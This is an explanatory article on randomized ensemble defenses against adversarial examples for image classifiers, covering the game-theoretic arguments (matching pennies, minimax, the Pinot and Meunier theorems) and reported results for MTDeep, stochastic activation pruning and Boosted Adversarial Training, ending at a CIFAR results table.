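# Randomized ensemble defenses against adversarial examples: the game-theoretic case and the adaptive attacks that tested it

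## Adversarial examples as a game, and what a randomized classifier is

A randomized ensemble is a defense against inputs that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier fail. The defender trains several classifiers, fixes a probability for each, and makes a new random draw for every input to choose which one labels it. The idea comes from game theory, where a player may do better by choosing at random if an opponent can predict and exploit their choice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, built a well-known defense on this idea and reported large gains. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, attacked that defense with a method designed for it and found it weaker than a single classifier with standard robust training. Much of the disagreement is about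 what to measure when a classifier's output is random.

### Perturbations, attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one but that a classifier gets wrong. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks.

"Looks almost the same" is hard to turn into a formula, so researchers use a distance instead. They let the attacker add any perturbation δ from a fixed set, usually a ball around the original image, and assume that nothing in the ball changes the correct label. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball, which limits the change to each color value. On CIFAR-10 its usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may independently raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in an image by up to 8.

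To find a harmful perturbation in such a ball, attackers mostly follow gradients. A network's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to nudge each color value to make the loss grow fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

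x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + s · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x(t), y)) ),

where y is the correct label, s is a small step size, and Π moves the result back into the ball if the step has left it. (The name says descent, though the attack climbs the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They also made it the core of adversarial training (AT): at each training step, replace the images with PGD-perturbed versions and adjust the network's weights to classify those correctly. This approximately solves a min-max problem, in which the outer minimization is over the weights and the inner maximization over the perturbations.

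Adversarial training raises robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may perturb each one, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Measured robust accuracy depends a good deal on the attack. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% for their network against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack, lists a model from the same work at 44.04%.

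A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate that a stronger attack can only lower. A defense that merely disrupts the usual attack will therefore look good until somebody writes a better attack. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack, while the best entry in April 2026 scored 73.71% under attack.

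### Matching pennies

The game-theoretic case for randomizing is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd; if they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Even's winnings are:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
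|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even shows tails | −1 | +1 |

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as always showing heads. A best response is the choice that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. If Even always shows heads, Odd's best response is tails, and Even loses a penny every round. If Even switches to tails, Odd's best response becomes heads. In every pair of pure strategies, one player would do better by switching.

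A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the choices. Suppose Even shows heads 70% of the time and Odd knows it. Odd then always shows tails, so Even wins 30% of rounds and loses 70%, for an average loss of 0.4 of a penny per round. If Even shows heads 50% of the time, Even's average winnings are zero whatever Odd does. If both players show heads half the time, each is playing a best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies has no pure Nash equilibrium, which is one where both strategies are pure.

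The odds are equal here because the payoffs are symmetric. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe a game in which a hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps its contents. Without randomizing, the hider can limit the loss to one coin by always using the left hand. Choosing each hand half the time is no better, because a chooser who always picks the right hand still gets one coin on average. But if the hider uses the left hand with probability 2/3, the chooser gets an average of 2/3 of a coin from either hand.

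The hider can announce the two-thirds probability in advance without doing any worse, as long as the coin's location in each round stays hidden. The same is true in any zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every such game has a value, a single number such that one player can guarantee an average gain of at least that much and the other can guarantee an average loss of at most that much. Karlin and Peres note in their statement of the theorem that these guarantees hold even if each player knows the other's strategy.

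### Drawing a classifier instead of taking a vote

Pinot and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a zero-sum game of this kind. The defender's strategy is a classifier, the attacker's is a rule for perturbing each input, and the attacker's payoff is the error rate. Unlike in matching pennies, the defender moves first by deploying a classifier, and the attacker then studies it and computes a best response. A deterministic defender is therefore like a player who has to show the coin before the opponent chooses. The game also has infinitely many strategies, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply to it directly.

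A randomized ensemble is the defender's mixed strategy over a finite set of classifiers. Call the members f₁ to f_M and their probabilities α₁ to α_M, which add up to one. For each input x the defender draws a member i with probability αᵢ and returns fᵢ(x). On an input with correct label y the expected accuracy is

Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x) = y},

where 1{…} equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. In words, add up the probabilities of the members that are right. With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third members right, the expected accuracy on that input is 0.7.

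The older way to use several classifiers is a voting ensemble, which runs all of them and combines their outputs by vote or average. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) uses, for comparison, a version that adds up the members' scores for each class and returns the class with the highest total. The ensemble contains no randomness, so an attacker faces one fixed function, though a more complicated one than a single classifier.

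Neither a majority vote nor a random draw is better on every input. If a perturbation fools only one of three equally weighted members, the vote still returns the correct label every time, while the draw returns it two times in three. If the perturbation fools two members into the same wrong label, the vote always fails, while the draw is still right one time in three. Pinot and colleagues describe this as a difference in volatility, because a vote ignores the other members once a majority agrees, while a draw always counts each member in proportion to its probability.

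Randomized ensembles also need less computation per input than voting ensembles, which for some users is their main attraction. A voting ensemble runs every member on every input. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that MRBoost, a strong recent example, needs about four times the computation of a single network with the same architecture. A randomized ensemble with members of equal size needs only as much computation per input as one member, although the defender still has to train and store them all.

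### Where the maximum goes

Without an attacker, picking a member of the ensemble at random is never more accurate than always using the best member. The ensemble's error rate is then a weighted average of its members' error rates, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

An attacker changes this because the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the draw. Dbouk and Shanbhag define the adversarial risk of a randomized ensemble accordingly:

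η(α) = E [ max over δ of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ].

The expectation E is over the data. For each image, the attacker looks for the single perturbation δ that fools members with the largest total probability. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. The maximum is outside the sum over members. Moving it inside would instead give the error rate against an attacker who sees which member the defender has drawn and tailors the perturbation to it.

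Suppose one perturbation of an image fools f₁ and another fools f₂, but none fools both, and the defender draws each classifier half the time. If the maximum over perturbations is outside the average over classifiers, either perturbation succeeds half the time, so the risk on this image is 1/2. If the maximum is inside the average, each classifier is tested against the perturbation that fools it, so the computed risk is 1. If the defender instead drew f₁ nine times in ten, the attacker would target f₁, and the correct risk would be 0.9.

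Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) work this out for a small classification problem in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Inputs are points on a line. Half the data has label −1 and is at 0. The other half has label +1 and is split evenly between the points −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Classifier f₁ outputs the label +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ only to the right of +1/2. Without an attacker, each misclassifies a quarter of the data because it misses one of the two groups labeled +1.

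Under attack, each classifier alone misclassifies every point. The attacker moves the positive points to 0, where both classifiers output −1, and moves the points at 0 into whichever region the classifier labels +1. If the defender instead draws f₁ or f₂ with probability 1/2 each, the positive half of the data is still misclassified, because a move to 0 fools both. But for the points at 0, the attacker has to guess which classifier will be drawn, since a move to −1 fools only f₁ and a move to +1 fools only f₂. Half of those attacks fail, so the total risk is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 instead of 1.

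For the points at 0, this is matching pennies again, with the attacker winning on a match. If the attacker always moved them to +1, a defender who knew this could always use f₁ and reduce the risk to 1/2. The attacker can prevent this by flipping a fair coin between the two moves. Neither side can then gain by changing alone, as long as the defender has only these two classifiers to choose from. That restriction matters because a classifier that output −1 everywhere would have a risk of only 1/2. The example therefore isolates the effect of drawing a classifier at random and is not a model of a good defense.

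A randomized classifier's adversarial risk is never higher than the weighted average of its members' own adversarial risks, because the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima. It is lower only when, on some inputs, no single perturbation does the most damage to every member. In the example, one perturbation fools both classifiers on the positive points, so randomizing doesn't reduce the risk there.

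### What the attacker knows

These calculations assume a white-box attacker, who has the full design of the defense and all of its trained weights. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) bases this assumption on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The guide also allows a defense to use fresh randomness for each input, provided that the attacker knows its distribution.

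Under the usual threat model for a randomized ensemble, the attacker knows every member and the probability of drawing each one, but not which member will be drawn. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) add that the draw must be independent of the input, since otherwise an attacker might be able to influence which member is chosen. An adaptive attack uses all of this knowledge against the particular defense. Such attacks often use expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the gradient averaged over the defense's randomness.

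Computer scientists who study randomized algorithms call the same opponent an oblivious adversary. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a memory task. A system has to remember N items but has room for only M. If it always keeps the first M, an adversary can ask for a later one and make it fail every time. If it chooses which M to keep uniformly at random, it has the same chance of failing on any item, 1 − M/N. With room for 15 items out of 20, the worst case improves from certain failure to failure one time in four, even if the adversary knows the whole procedure except the random choice.

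The adversarial risk already assumes that the attacker knows the ensemble's probabilities, because its maximum is over perturbations chosen with that knowledge. Publishing the probabilities therefore doesn't defeat a randomized ensemble, just as a player of matching pennies loses no advantage by announcing that they will flip a fair coin. The definition covers only one random draw per attack, and an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets more chances. If an ensemble falls short of its reported robust accuracy on a single attempt, it is because the original evaluation missed perturbations that fool classifiers with a larger combined probability.

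## The argument that randomizing beats any single classifier

The case for randomized ensembles rests mainly on two theorems that Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020. In their version of the game, no classifier and attack are best responses to each other, and for any single classifier there is a mixture of two that does better under attack. Both theorems assume the attacker is penalized for perturbing inputs, but standard tests of robust accuracy don't include this penalty. Meunier and colleagues later removed the penalty, let both players randomize, and proved that the resulting game has at least approximate equilibria.

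### An attacker who moves the data

The 2020 game has two labels, −1 and +1, and the attacker perturbs inputs using two maps, φ₋₁ and φ₁, one for each label. The map φ₁ sends every input x whose correct label is +1 to a point φ₁(x) at most ε away, and φ₋₁ does the same for inputs whose correct label is −1. The attacker therefore shifts the whole data distribution at once, and the payoff is the classifier's error rate on the shifted data.

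In this plain form the game can have a pure equilibrium, which Pinot and colleagues consider trivial. They illustrate it with inputs on a line and a bell curve for each class. Suppose the classes are equally common, their curves have the same width, class −1 is centered at −2 and class +1 at +2, and the attacker may move each point by up to 0.5. The best classifier for unaltered data splits the line at 0. No attack hurts this classifier more than shifting every +1 point left by 0.5 and every −1 point right by 0.5. This moves the centers to −1.5 and +1.5, but the best split is still at 0, so neither player has a reason to change.

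Much of this attack is wasted effort. It moves points that are too far from the boundary to cross it, and it moves points that the classifier already gets wrong. An attacker who pays nothing has no reason to avoid such moves. Pinot and colleagues find this unrealistic: against a self-driving car, it would mean altering every image that the camera might receive on any trip. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, which becomes

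error rate − λ · Ω(φ), with λ between 0 and 1.

The analysis covers two versions of the penalty Ω. The mass penalty is the share of the data that the attacker moves, and it represents a limit on how many queries the attacker can send. The norm penalty is the average distance moved. Each perturbation is still limited to ε under both penalties.

### Why the penalized game has no pure equilibrium

Under the mass penalty, turning a correct answer into a wrong one gains the attacker 1 minus a penalty of λ, and this net gain is positive. All other moves incur the same penalty and gain nothing. The attacker's best response is therefore to push across the boundary exactly the points that the classifier gets right and that lie within ε of it. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves the same points, but only as far as the boundary, where a point already counts as an error.

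The defender's best response to a fixed attack is to give each region the label that is more common there after the attack. If the shifted data has a density, this is the Bayes-optimal classifier for that data, which has the lowest possible error rate.

A single classifier and an attack can't be best responses to each other. Take any classifier h and an optimal attack on it, and look at the strip within ε of the boundary on the side that h labels +1. The attacker moves every +1 point out of this strip but leaves the −1 points there, because h already gets them wrong. (Some such points must exist, since the proof assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the input space.) The defender would do better to relabel the strip −1, so h is not a best response to the attack. Relabeling moves the boundary, and a different attack becomes optimal.

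Without the penalty, the attacker in the bell-curve example also shifts +1 points from farther out into the strip, so the defender has no reason to relabel it. More generally, Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that with two classes, no penalty and a defender who may choose any decision region, a pure equilibrium exists for any pair of class distributions. The linear-classifier game in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) also has a pure equilibrium. There the attacker shifts the non-robust features until their averages no longer differ between the classes, and the defender gives those features zero weight. The absence of a pure equilibrium is therefore a property of the penalized game and doesn't hold for adversarial examples in general.

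As Pinot and colleagues point out, their theorem implies that adversarial training never settles in the penalized game, because training a classifier against an attack φ changes the classifier, and φ is then no longer the optimal attack on it. They also conclude that no deterministic classifier can be optimally robust against every attack, which is more than the theorem shows. A game without a pure equilibrium can still have a best pure strategy for a player who moves first. In the coin-hiding game from Karlin and Peres, which has no pure equilibrium, the hider's best pure strategy is to always hide one coin in the left hand. Pinot and colleagues needed a separate theorem to show that randomizing beats every single classifier.

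### Mixing a classifier with the answer to its attack

That theorem, titled "Randomization matters" like the paper, starts from an arbitrary classifier h₁. Let φ be an optimal attack on h₁, and let h₂ be the defender's best response to φ. The defender then draws h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. Under the mass penalty, if

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1,

the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than h₁. The comparison allows the attacker to adapt: h₁ faces its own optimal attack and the mixture faces an optimal attack on the mixture.

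Because α must exceed both λ and 1 − λ, h₁ always gets more than half of the probability. If λ is 0.3, α has to be above 0.7, and if λ is 0.1, above 0.9. The theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement, which depends on h₁ and the data.

The defender builds h₂ to withstand the attack that works on h₁, so a perturbation aimed at h₁ fails whenever the defender draws h₂. But h₂ has weaknesses of its own, which give the attacker more points to choose from. Mixing helps if the benefit from attacks that now fail some of the time exceeds the harm from the new ones.

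Pinot and colleagues illustrate this trade with a drawing of two sets of points on either side of a straight boundary. Against the Bayes-optimal classifier, the attacker can fool 8 points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, for a total of 7. The mixture uses either the original classifier or its best response, each with probability 1/2. Six of the original attacks now work half the time, the other two always work, and three new attacks work half the time. The expected number of successes is 6 × 0.5 + 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5.

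### What the condition on α does

The proof in the paper's supplement shows where the condition comes from. It uses a simplified h₂, which is h₁ with its boundary moved a distance ε into the +1 side, so the two classifiers differ only in that strip, which h₂ labels −1. A full best response would also relabel the matching strip on the other side. The risk can change only for four groups of points. The table gives the attacker's best net payoff per point in each group for α = 0.8, first with a penalty of λ = 0.3 and then with none.

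| Points | h₁ alone, λ = 0.3 | Mixture, λ = 0.3 | h₁ alone, no charge | Mixture, no charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 points in the strip | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 points beyond the strip but within ε of it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 points across the boundary, within reach of the strip | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −1 points in the strip | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The +1 points just beyond the strip explain the lower limit of 1 − λ. Both classifiers label these points correctly when the attacker leaves them alone. Pushing one into the strip fools h₂ but not h₁, so the attacker gains only 1 − α, or 0.2, and incurs a penalty of λ, or 0.3. In the proof, this appears as a term max(0, 1 − α − λ), which is zero once α is at least 1 − λ. The condition makes h₂ so unlikely to be drawn that fooling it alone gains the attacker no more than the penalty, but it doesn't make h₂ harder to fool.

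The other limit, α > λ, concerns the +1 points inside the strip. Here h₂ is already wrong, so the attacker gains 1 − α without moving the point. Pushing the point across the original boundary fools both classifiers and gains 1 − λ, the same as against h₁ alone. When α > λ, pushing gains more, so the attacker does no better than before.

With both limits in place, the mixture loses nothing on the +1 points and gains on the −1 points. The terms of the proof add up to a total improvement of 1 − α times the share of the data made up of −1 points in the strip or within reach of it. Because α must exceed 1 − λ, 1 − α is less than λ, and so is the guaranteed improvement for this h₂. If λ is 0.01, the guaranteed improvement is less than one percentage point.

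The argument for the norm penalty, which grows with the distance moved, is similar. A very short move into the strip would incur almost no penalty, so the proof uses a narrower relabeled strip with a buffer of width b around it. Reaching the strip from outside then incurs a penalty of at least λb, and the theorem requires α > 1 − λb (together with α > λ(ε − b)). An attack that fools only h₂ again gains less than the penalty it incurs.

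### When attacks are free

Standard tests of robust accuracy count every successful perturbation within the limit as a full error and impose no penalty for making it. This corresponds to λ = 0, which the theorem excludes. As λ approaches zero, the condition approaches α > 1, which no probability can satisfy, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks to zero.

The last two columns of the table show what changes when attacks carry no penalty. The mixture no longer helps on the −1 points in the strip, because the attacker can push them to where both classifiers are wrong. The +1 points just beyond the strip are now worth attacking. Compared with h₁, the mixture raises the expected error by 1 − α on each of those +1 points and lowers it by 1 − α on each of the −1 points across the boundary. If these −1 points are more numerous, the mixture beats h₁, but h₂ alone beats the mixture because it changes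 the error on each point by 1 instead of 1 − α. If they are less numerous, h₁ alone is best. Without an attack penalty, mixing these two classifiers therefore never beats the better of them.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that mixing gives no gain for any set of two-class classifiers whose boundaries are parallel. If the attacker can fool each of two such classifiers at a point, one perturbation fools both, so choosing between them at random doesn't hinder the attacker. Other pairs of classifiers can gain from mixing when the attacker faces no penalty for perturbing inputs, as the three-point example from Meunier and colleagues showed. But that gain depends on having enough inputs where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation, and the 2020 theorem doesn't guarantee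 that any exist.

In the drawing with 8, 7 and 6.5 successful attacks, the attacker faces no penalty and α is 0.5, which is outside the theorem's range for every λ. The drawing also gives no count for the second classifier alone. Two of the old attacks fool both classifiers, and three new ones fool the second. If no other perturbation fools the second classifier on the remaining six points, using it alone would allow 5 successful attacks, fewer than the mixture's 6.5.

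The same gap exists between the theorem and the experiments on BAT (Boosted Adversarial Training), the two-classifier ensemble that Pinot and colleagues based on it. They gave the first classifier a probability of 0.8 and counted every successful perturbation within the limit as a full error. For that probability, the mass-penalty theorem applies only if λ is between 0.2 and 0.8, so each perturbation would have to carry a penalty of at least a fifth of what a certain success is worth to the attacker. Later summaries sometimes omit the penalty. In 2023, for instance, Dbouk and Shanbhag described the paper as showing that a more robust randomized ensemble exists for every deterministic classifier. With two classes and no penalty, that can't be true if the defender may use any decision region, because some deterministic classifier is then already optimal.

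### When both players randomize

Pinot and colleagues proved their theorem for an attacker who doesn't randomize, and left open whether the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Their game did not meet the conditions that the usual minimax theorems need, such as compactness, which means roughly that a sequence of allowed strategies can't converge to one that isn't allowed.

Meunier and colleagues got around this by having the attacker pick a new data distribution instead of maps. The attacker may send copies of the same input to different places at random, as long as no copy moves farther than ε. The set of distributions the attacker can reach this way is convex and compact. The defender picks a probability distribution over classifiers, and the expected loss is linear in each player's choice. This game has no penalty and allows any number of classes. The loss must be bounded and meet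 a mild continuity condition, which the ordinary error rate does for two-class neural networks with continuous activation functions.

Their main result concerns the order of play. Write R(μ, Q) for the expected error when the defender uses the mixture μ and the attacker produces the data distribution Q. Then

max over Q of min over μ of R(μ, Q) ≤ min over μ of max over Q of R(μ, Q).

The attacker commits first on the left side, and the defender commits first on the right, as with a deployed classifier. (Strictly, the minima are limits that the defender may only be able to approach.) The inequality, known as weak duality, holds in every zero-sum game because the player who moves second can take the other's choice into account. For any mixture μ₀ and any attack Q₀, the defender's best response to Q₀ gives an error of at most R(μ₀, Q₀), and the attacker's best response to μ₀ gives an error of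 at least R(μ₀, Q₀). Since this is true of every pair, the left side can't exceed the right.

The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, which measures the advantage of moving second. In the three-point example with two classifiers, the gap is 1/2 if neither player may randomize, because the risk is 1 when the defender commits first and 1/2 when the attacker does. If both may randomize, the order no longer matters and the gap is zero.

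Meunier and colleagues proved that, in general, moving second gives no advantage once both players may randomize. Against an optimal mixture of classifiers, an attacker who knows the probabilities can do no more damage than one who had to choose an attack without seeing the defense. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender may not have one, but can get as close to the lowest possible risk as desired, which gives an approximate equilibrium for any tolerance above zero. If the defender has a finite list of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists. The attacker can benefit from randomizing only when moving first, because once the defender has fixed a mixture, some deterministic attack does as much damage as any random one.

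Pinot and colleagues stated that the inequality is always strict in their deterministic, penalized game. They took this to mean that a transferable attack, designed to work on any classifier, can't match one tailored to a particular classifier. But the lack of a pure equilibrium doesn't by itself prove that the inequality is strict. The two sides can be equal even if no single choice by the defender reaches the common value, as the approximate equilibria of Meunier and colleagues illustrate.

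Even with a zero gap, randomizing may not help. A zero gap means that a randomized defender's best risk equals the value of the game when the attacker moves first. A deterministic defender's best risk can't be lower, but it may be the same. Meunier and colleagues point out that an optimal deterministic classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart, and they left open exactly when a defender needs to randomize. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict between the theorems to which classifiers the defender can use. The results in favor of deterministic classifiers assume that the defender can use any classifier, while in practice a defender is limited to a set such as linear classifiers or networks with a fixed number of layers.

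A simulation by Meunier and colleagues shows how much such a limit can matter. They placed one class in a cluster at the origin of a plane and split the other between clusters three units to the left and right. The defender had ten randomly generated linear classifiers. No straight line can separate a middle cluster from clusters on both sides, so all ten fit the data poorly. The best mixture of them had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier whenever the attacker could move points by more than 2 units. The comparison didn't include a deterministic classifier with a curved boundary.

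### What the theorems leave to training

Both papers prove that certain strategies exist or improve on others, but anyone training an ensemble still has to find those strategies. The 2020 theorem requires exact best responses: an optimal attack on h₁, the best classifier h₂ against that attack, and then an optimal attack on the mixture. In practice, PGD or a similar method replaces the optimal attack, and a network trained on the perturbed images replaces the best classifier. If the attack misses harmful perturbations, h₂ is trained against the wrong attack, and the mixture's measured risk is too low.

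Finding the exact best attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, as Meunier and colleagues note, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case. Their first algorithm for choosing the probabilities of a fixed list of classifiers simply assumes access to near-optimal attacks. At each round it computes an attack on the current mixture, measures how much each member loses to it, and shifts probability away from the members that lose most. For M classifiers and T rounds, the best mixture it finds has an error rate on the training data within

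2κ + 2√(M/T)

of the optimum, where κ is the error that comes from using an inexact attack. With two classifiers, bringing the second term down to 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds, each with an attack on the whole training set. More rounds do nothing to reduce the first term. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) likewise takes the existence of an equilibrium from Meunier and colleagues and treats the search for it as a separate problem, for which it uses a regularized version of the game.

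The theorems also concern risk under the true data distribution, but training uses a finite sample, so a best response on the training images may do worse on new ones. The assumption that both classes occur everywhere in the input space is also strong for photographs, since it implies that any image of a ship has some chance of having the label "frog".

The available classifiers also differ. In the 2020 game, the defender may use the sign of any continuous function, so h₂ can relabel a strip that follows every bend of h₁'s boundary at a distance of ε. A particular network may be unable to represent the resulting boundary, and even if it can, training may not find it. The same theorem covers only two classes, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten.

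Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that BAT has no certified accuracy, meaning no proven lower limit on its accuracy under attack, but they also write that their theorem ensures BAT performs at least as well as the classifier it starts from. That guarantee would require exact best responses, a penalty on perturbations and a probability within the stated range. Without these conditions, experiments must determine whether a trained mixture improves on its first classifier, and their results depend on how strong the attacks are.

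## Defenses built as mixed strategies and the gains they reported

Several groups built randomized classifiers on game-theoretic grounds before the theorems of 2020, and others refined the approach afterward. All reported higher accuracy under attack than a deterministic baseline, with gains of about one to 20 percentage points. The largest gains came from tests in which the attacker could only choose from a short list of ready-made perturbations.

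### Forerunners

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) studied spam and malware filters that use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features and labels the input by the sign of the total. The defender chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and draws the weights from those bell curves. The attacker chooses a bell curve for each malicious sample in the same way. The defender's cost grows with errors and with large weights. The attacker's cost grows when the filter catches a sample and with the squared distance the sample has moved. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and the players move simultaneously. Each player's expected cost is convex in that player's own means and standard deviations. If these stay within bounds, the convexity guarantees at least one equilibrium, which a gradient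 method then searches for.

In the tests, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier moved each malicious sample as far as a budget allowed in the most damaging direction. The score was the share of malicious samples that the classifier caught while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones. As the budget grew, the randomized SVM held up better on spam and PDF malware than a standard SVM or NashSVM, the deterministic version of the same game. But InvarSVM, another deterministic method, also held up well on both. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the spam result to the more even weights of the randomized SVM and InvarSVM, which force an attacker to change more features. They leave open how this relates to the use of probability distributions, so the experiments don't show that the randomness itself helped.

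*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) came closer to a randomized ensemble as defined here. It borrows the moving target defense from software security, where a system keeps switching configurations so that an attacker can't prepare for one of them. MTDeep holds several neural networks and draws one for each image. The defender first commits to the probability of drawing each network, and the attacker learns these probabilities by observing the system and picks the most damaging attack. The game also includes legitimate users, so the choice of probabilities depends on accuracy on unaltered images too.

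For handwritten digits, the defender had a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron (a simpler design) and a recurrent network. The attacker had one attack per network, made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step of the largest allowed size. The first three rows below give each network's accuracy in percent, and the last two rows are derived from them. In the game's solution, the defender draws the networks with probabilities 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665.

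| | Attack made for convolutional | Attack made for perceptron | Attack made for recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recurrent network | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Equal probabilities | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| Game's probabilities | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

The game's probabilities make all three attacks equally effective and improve the worst case from 11.6% for the best single network to 29.2%. On ImageNet, the same method drew from four of six available networks and reached 42%, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

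These figures are accurate for the game that Sengupta and colleagues set up, but its attacker is weak because it has to use one of the listed attacks on every image and can't search for a perturbation that fools several networks together. Such perturbations seem to be common, since the table shows that the attack made for the perceptron also cuts the recurrent network's accuracy to 24.1%. The ImageNet attacks were weaker still because each was a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

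In a further test with adversarially trained networks, the paper's text gives an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the convolutional network, yet it also concludes that MTDeep can never be less secure than its members. The 24% probably comes from choosing among the networks with equal probability, which would give about 23% on the printed error rates. Choosing the convolutional network about 60% of the time and the perceptron otherwise would give about 16%. Both estimates are very rough because some of the printed rates come from only 20 test images.

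### Randomness inside one network

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, also started from a zero-sum game between attacker and defender, whose optimal strategies are in general mixed. Their defense needs only one trained network. Each time the network runs, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly deletes some of its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In a layer with activations h₁ to hₐ, it works as follows:

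1. Give activation j the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.
2. Draw r activations with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each remaining activation by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, its probability of coming up at least once.

The last step keeps each activation's average value the same as before pruning. In a layer of 100 activations with r = 100, for example, an activation of average size has p = 0.01 and survives about 63% of the time, and when it survives, SAP scales it up by a factor of about 1.6. Larger activations survive more often. SAP therefore mostly preserves accuracy on unaltered images, and the defender can add it to a trained network without retraining.

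Although the game motivates SAP, the pruning probabilities depend on the size of the activations and not on what an attacker would do, so there is no reason to expect this mixed strategy to be optimal.

On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered the accuracy of the network without SAP from 89.8% to 56.4% by changing each color value by at most 2. Dhillon and colleagues also added SAP to an adversarially trained network. This lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 74.1% and hardly changed accuracy under small perturbations. It raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points at a perturbation of 16 and by 7.9 points at 32, which are two and four times the usual limit.

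The attacker in these tests knew about the pruning and averaged the gradient over random samples of it, but mostly took one step. Dhillon and colleagues also ran an iterative attack, which was noisier and took much more computation against SAP than against an ordinary network. They scored the average output of several runs, so their figures apply to something closer to a voting ensemble than to a single random draw. Stronger iterative attacks later defeated SAP.

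### Boosted Adversarial Training

With BAT, Pinot and colleagues turned their 2020 theorem into a training procedure. The defender first trains a network h₁ adversarially, using 20 steps of PGD with the usual limit of 0.031. The defender then attacks h₁ on every training image and gives a second network, h₂, ordinary training on the perturbed images with their correct labels. h₂ stands in for the theorem's best response to the attack on h₁. For each input, the defender draws h₁ with probability 0.8 or h₂ with probability 0.2, weights found by a search.

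Pinot and colleagues compared BAT with a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using the same wide network architecture for both methods. The main attack was adaptive PGD, which runs PGD on an exact weighted average over the members. The second was an adapted version of the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For C&W, they limited the perturbation's size, measured by Euclidean distance, to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

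| | No attack | Adaptive PGD | C&W, 0.4 | C&W, 0.6 | C&W, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AT | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, BAT | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, AT | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, BAT | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

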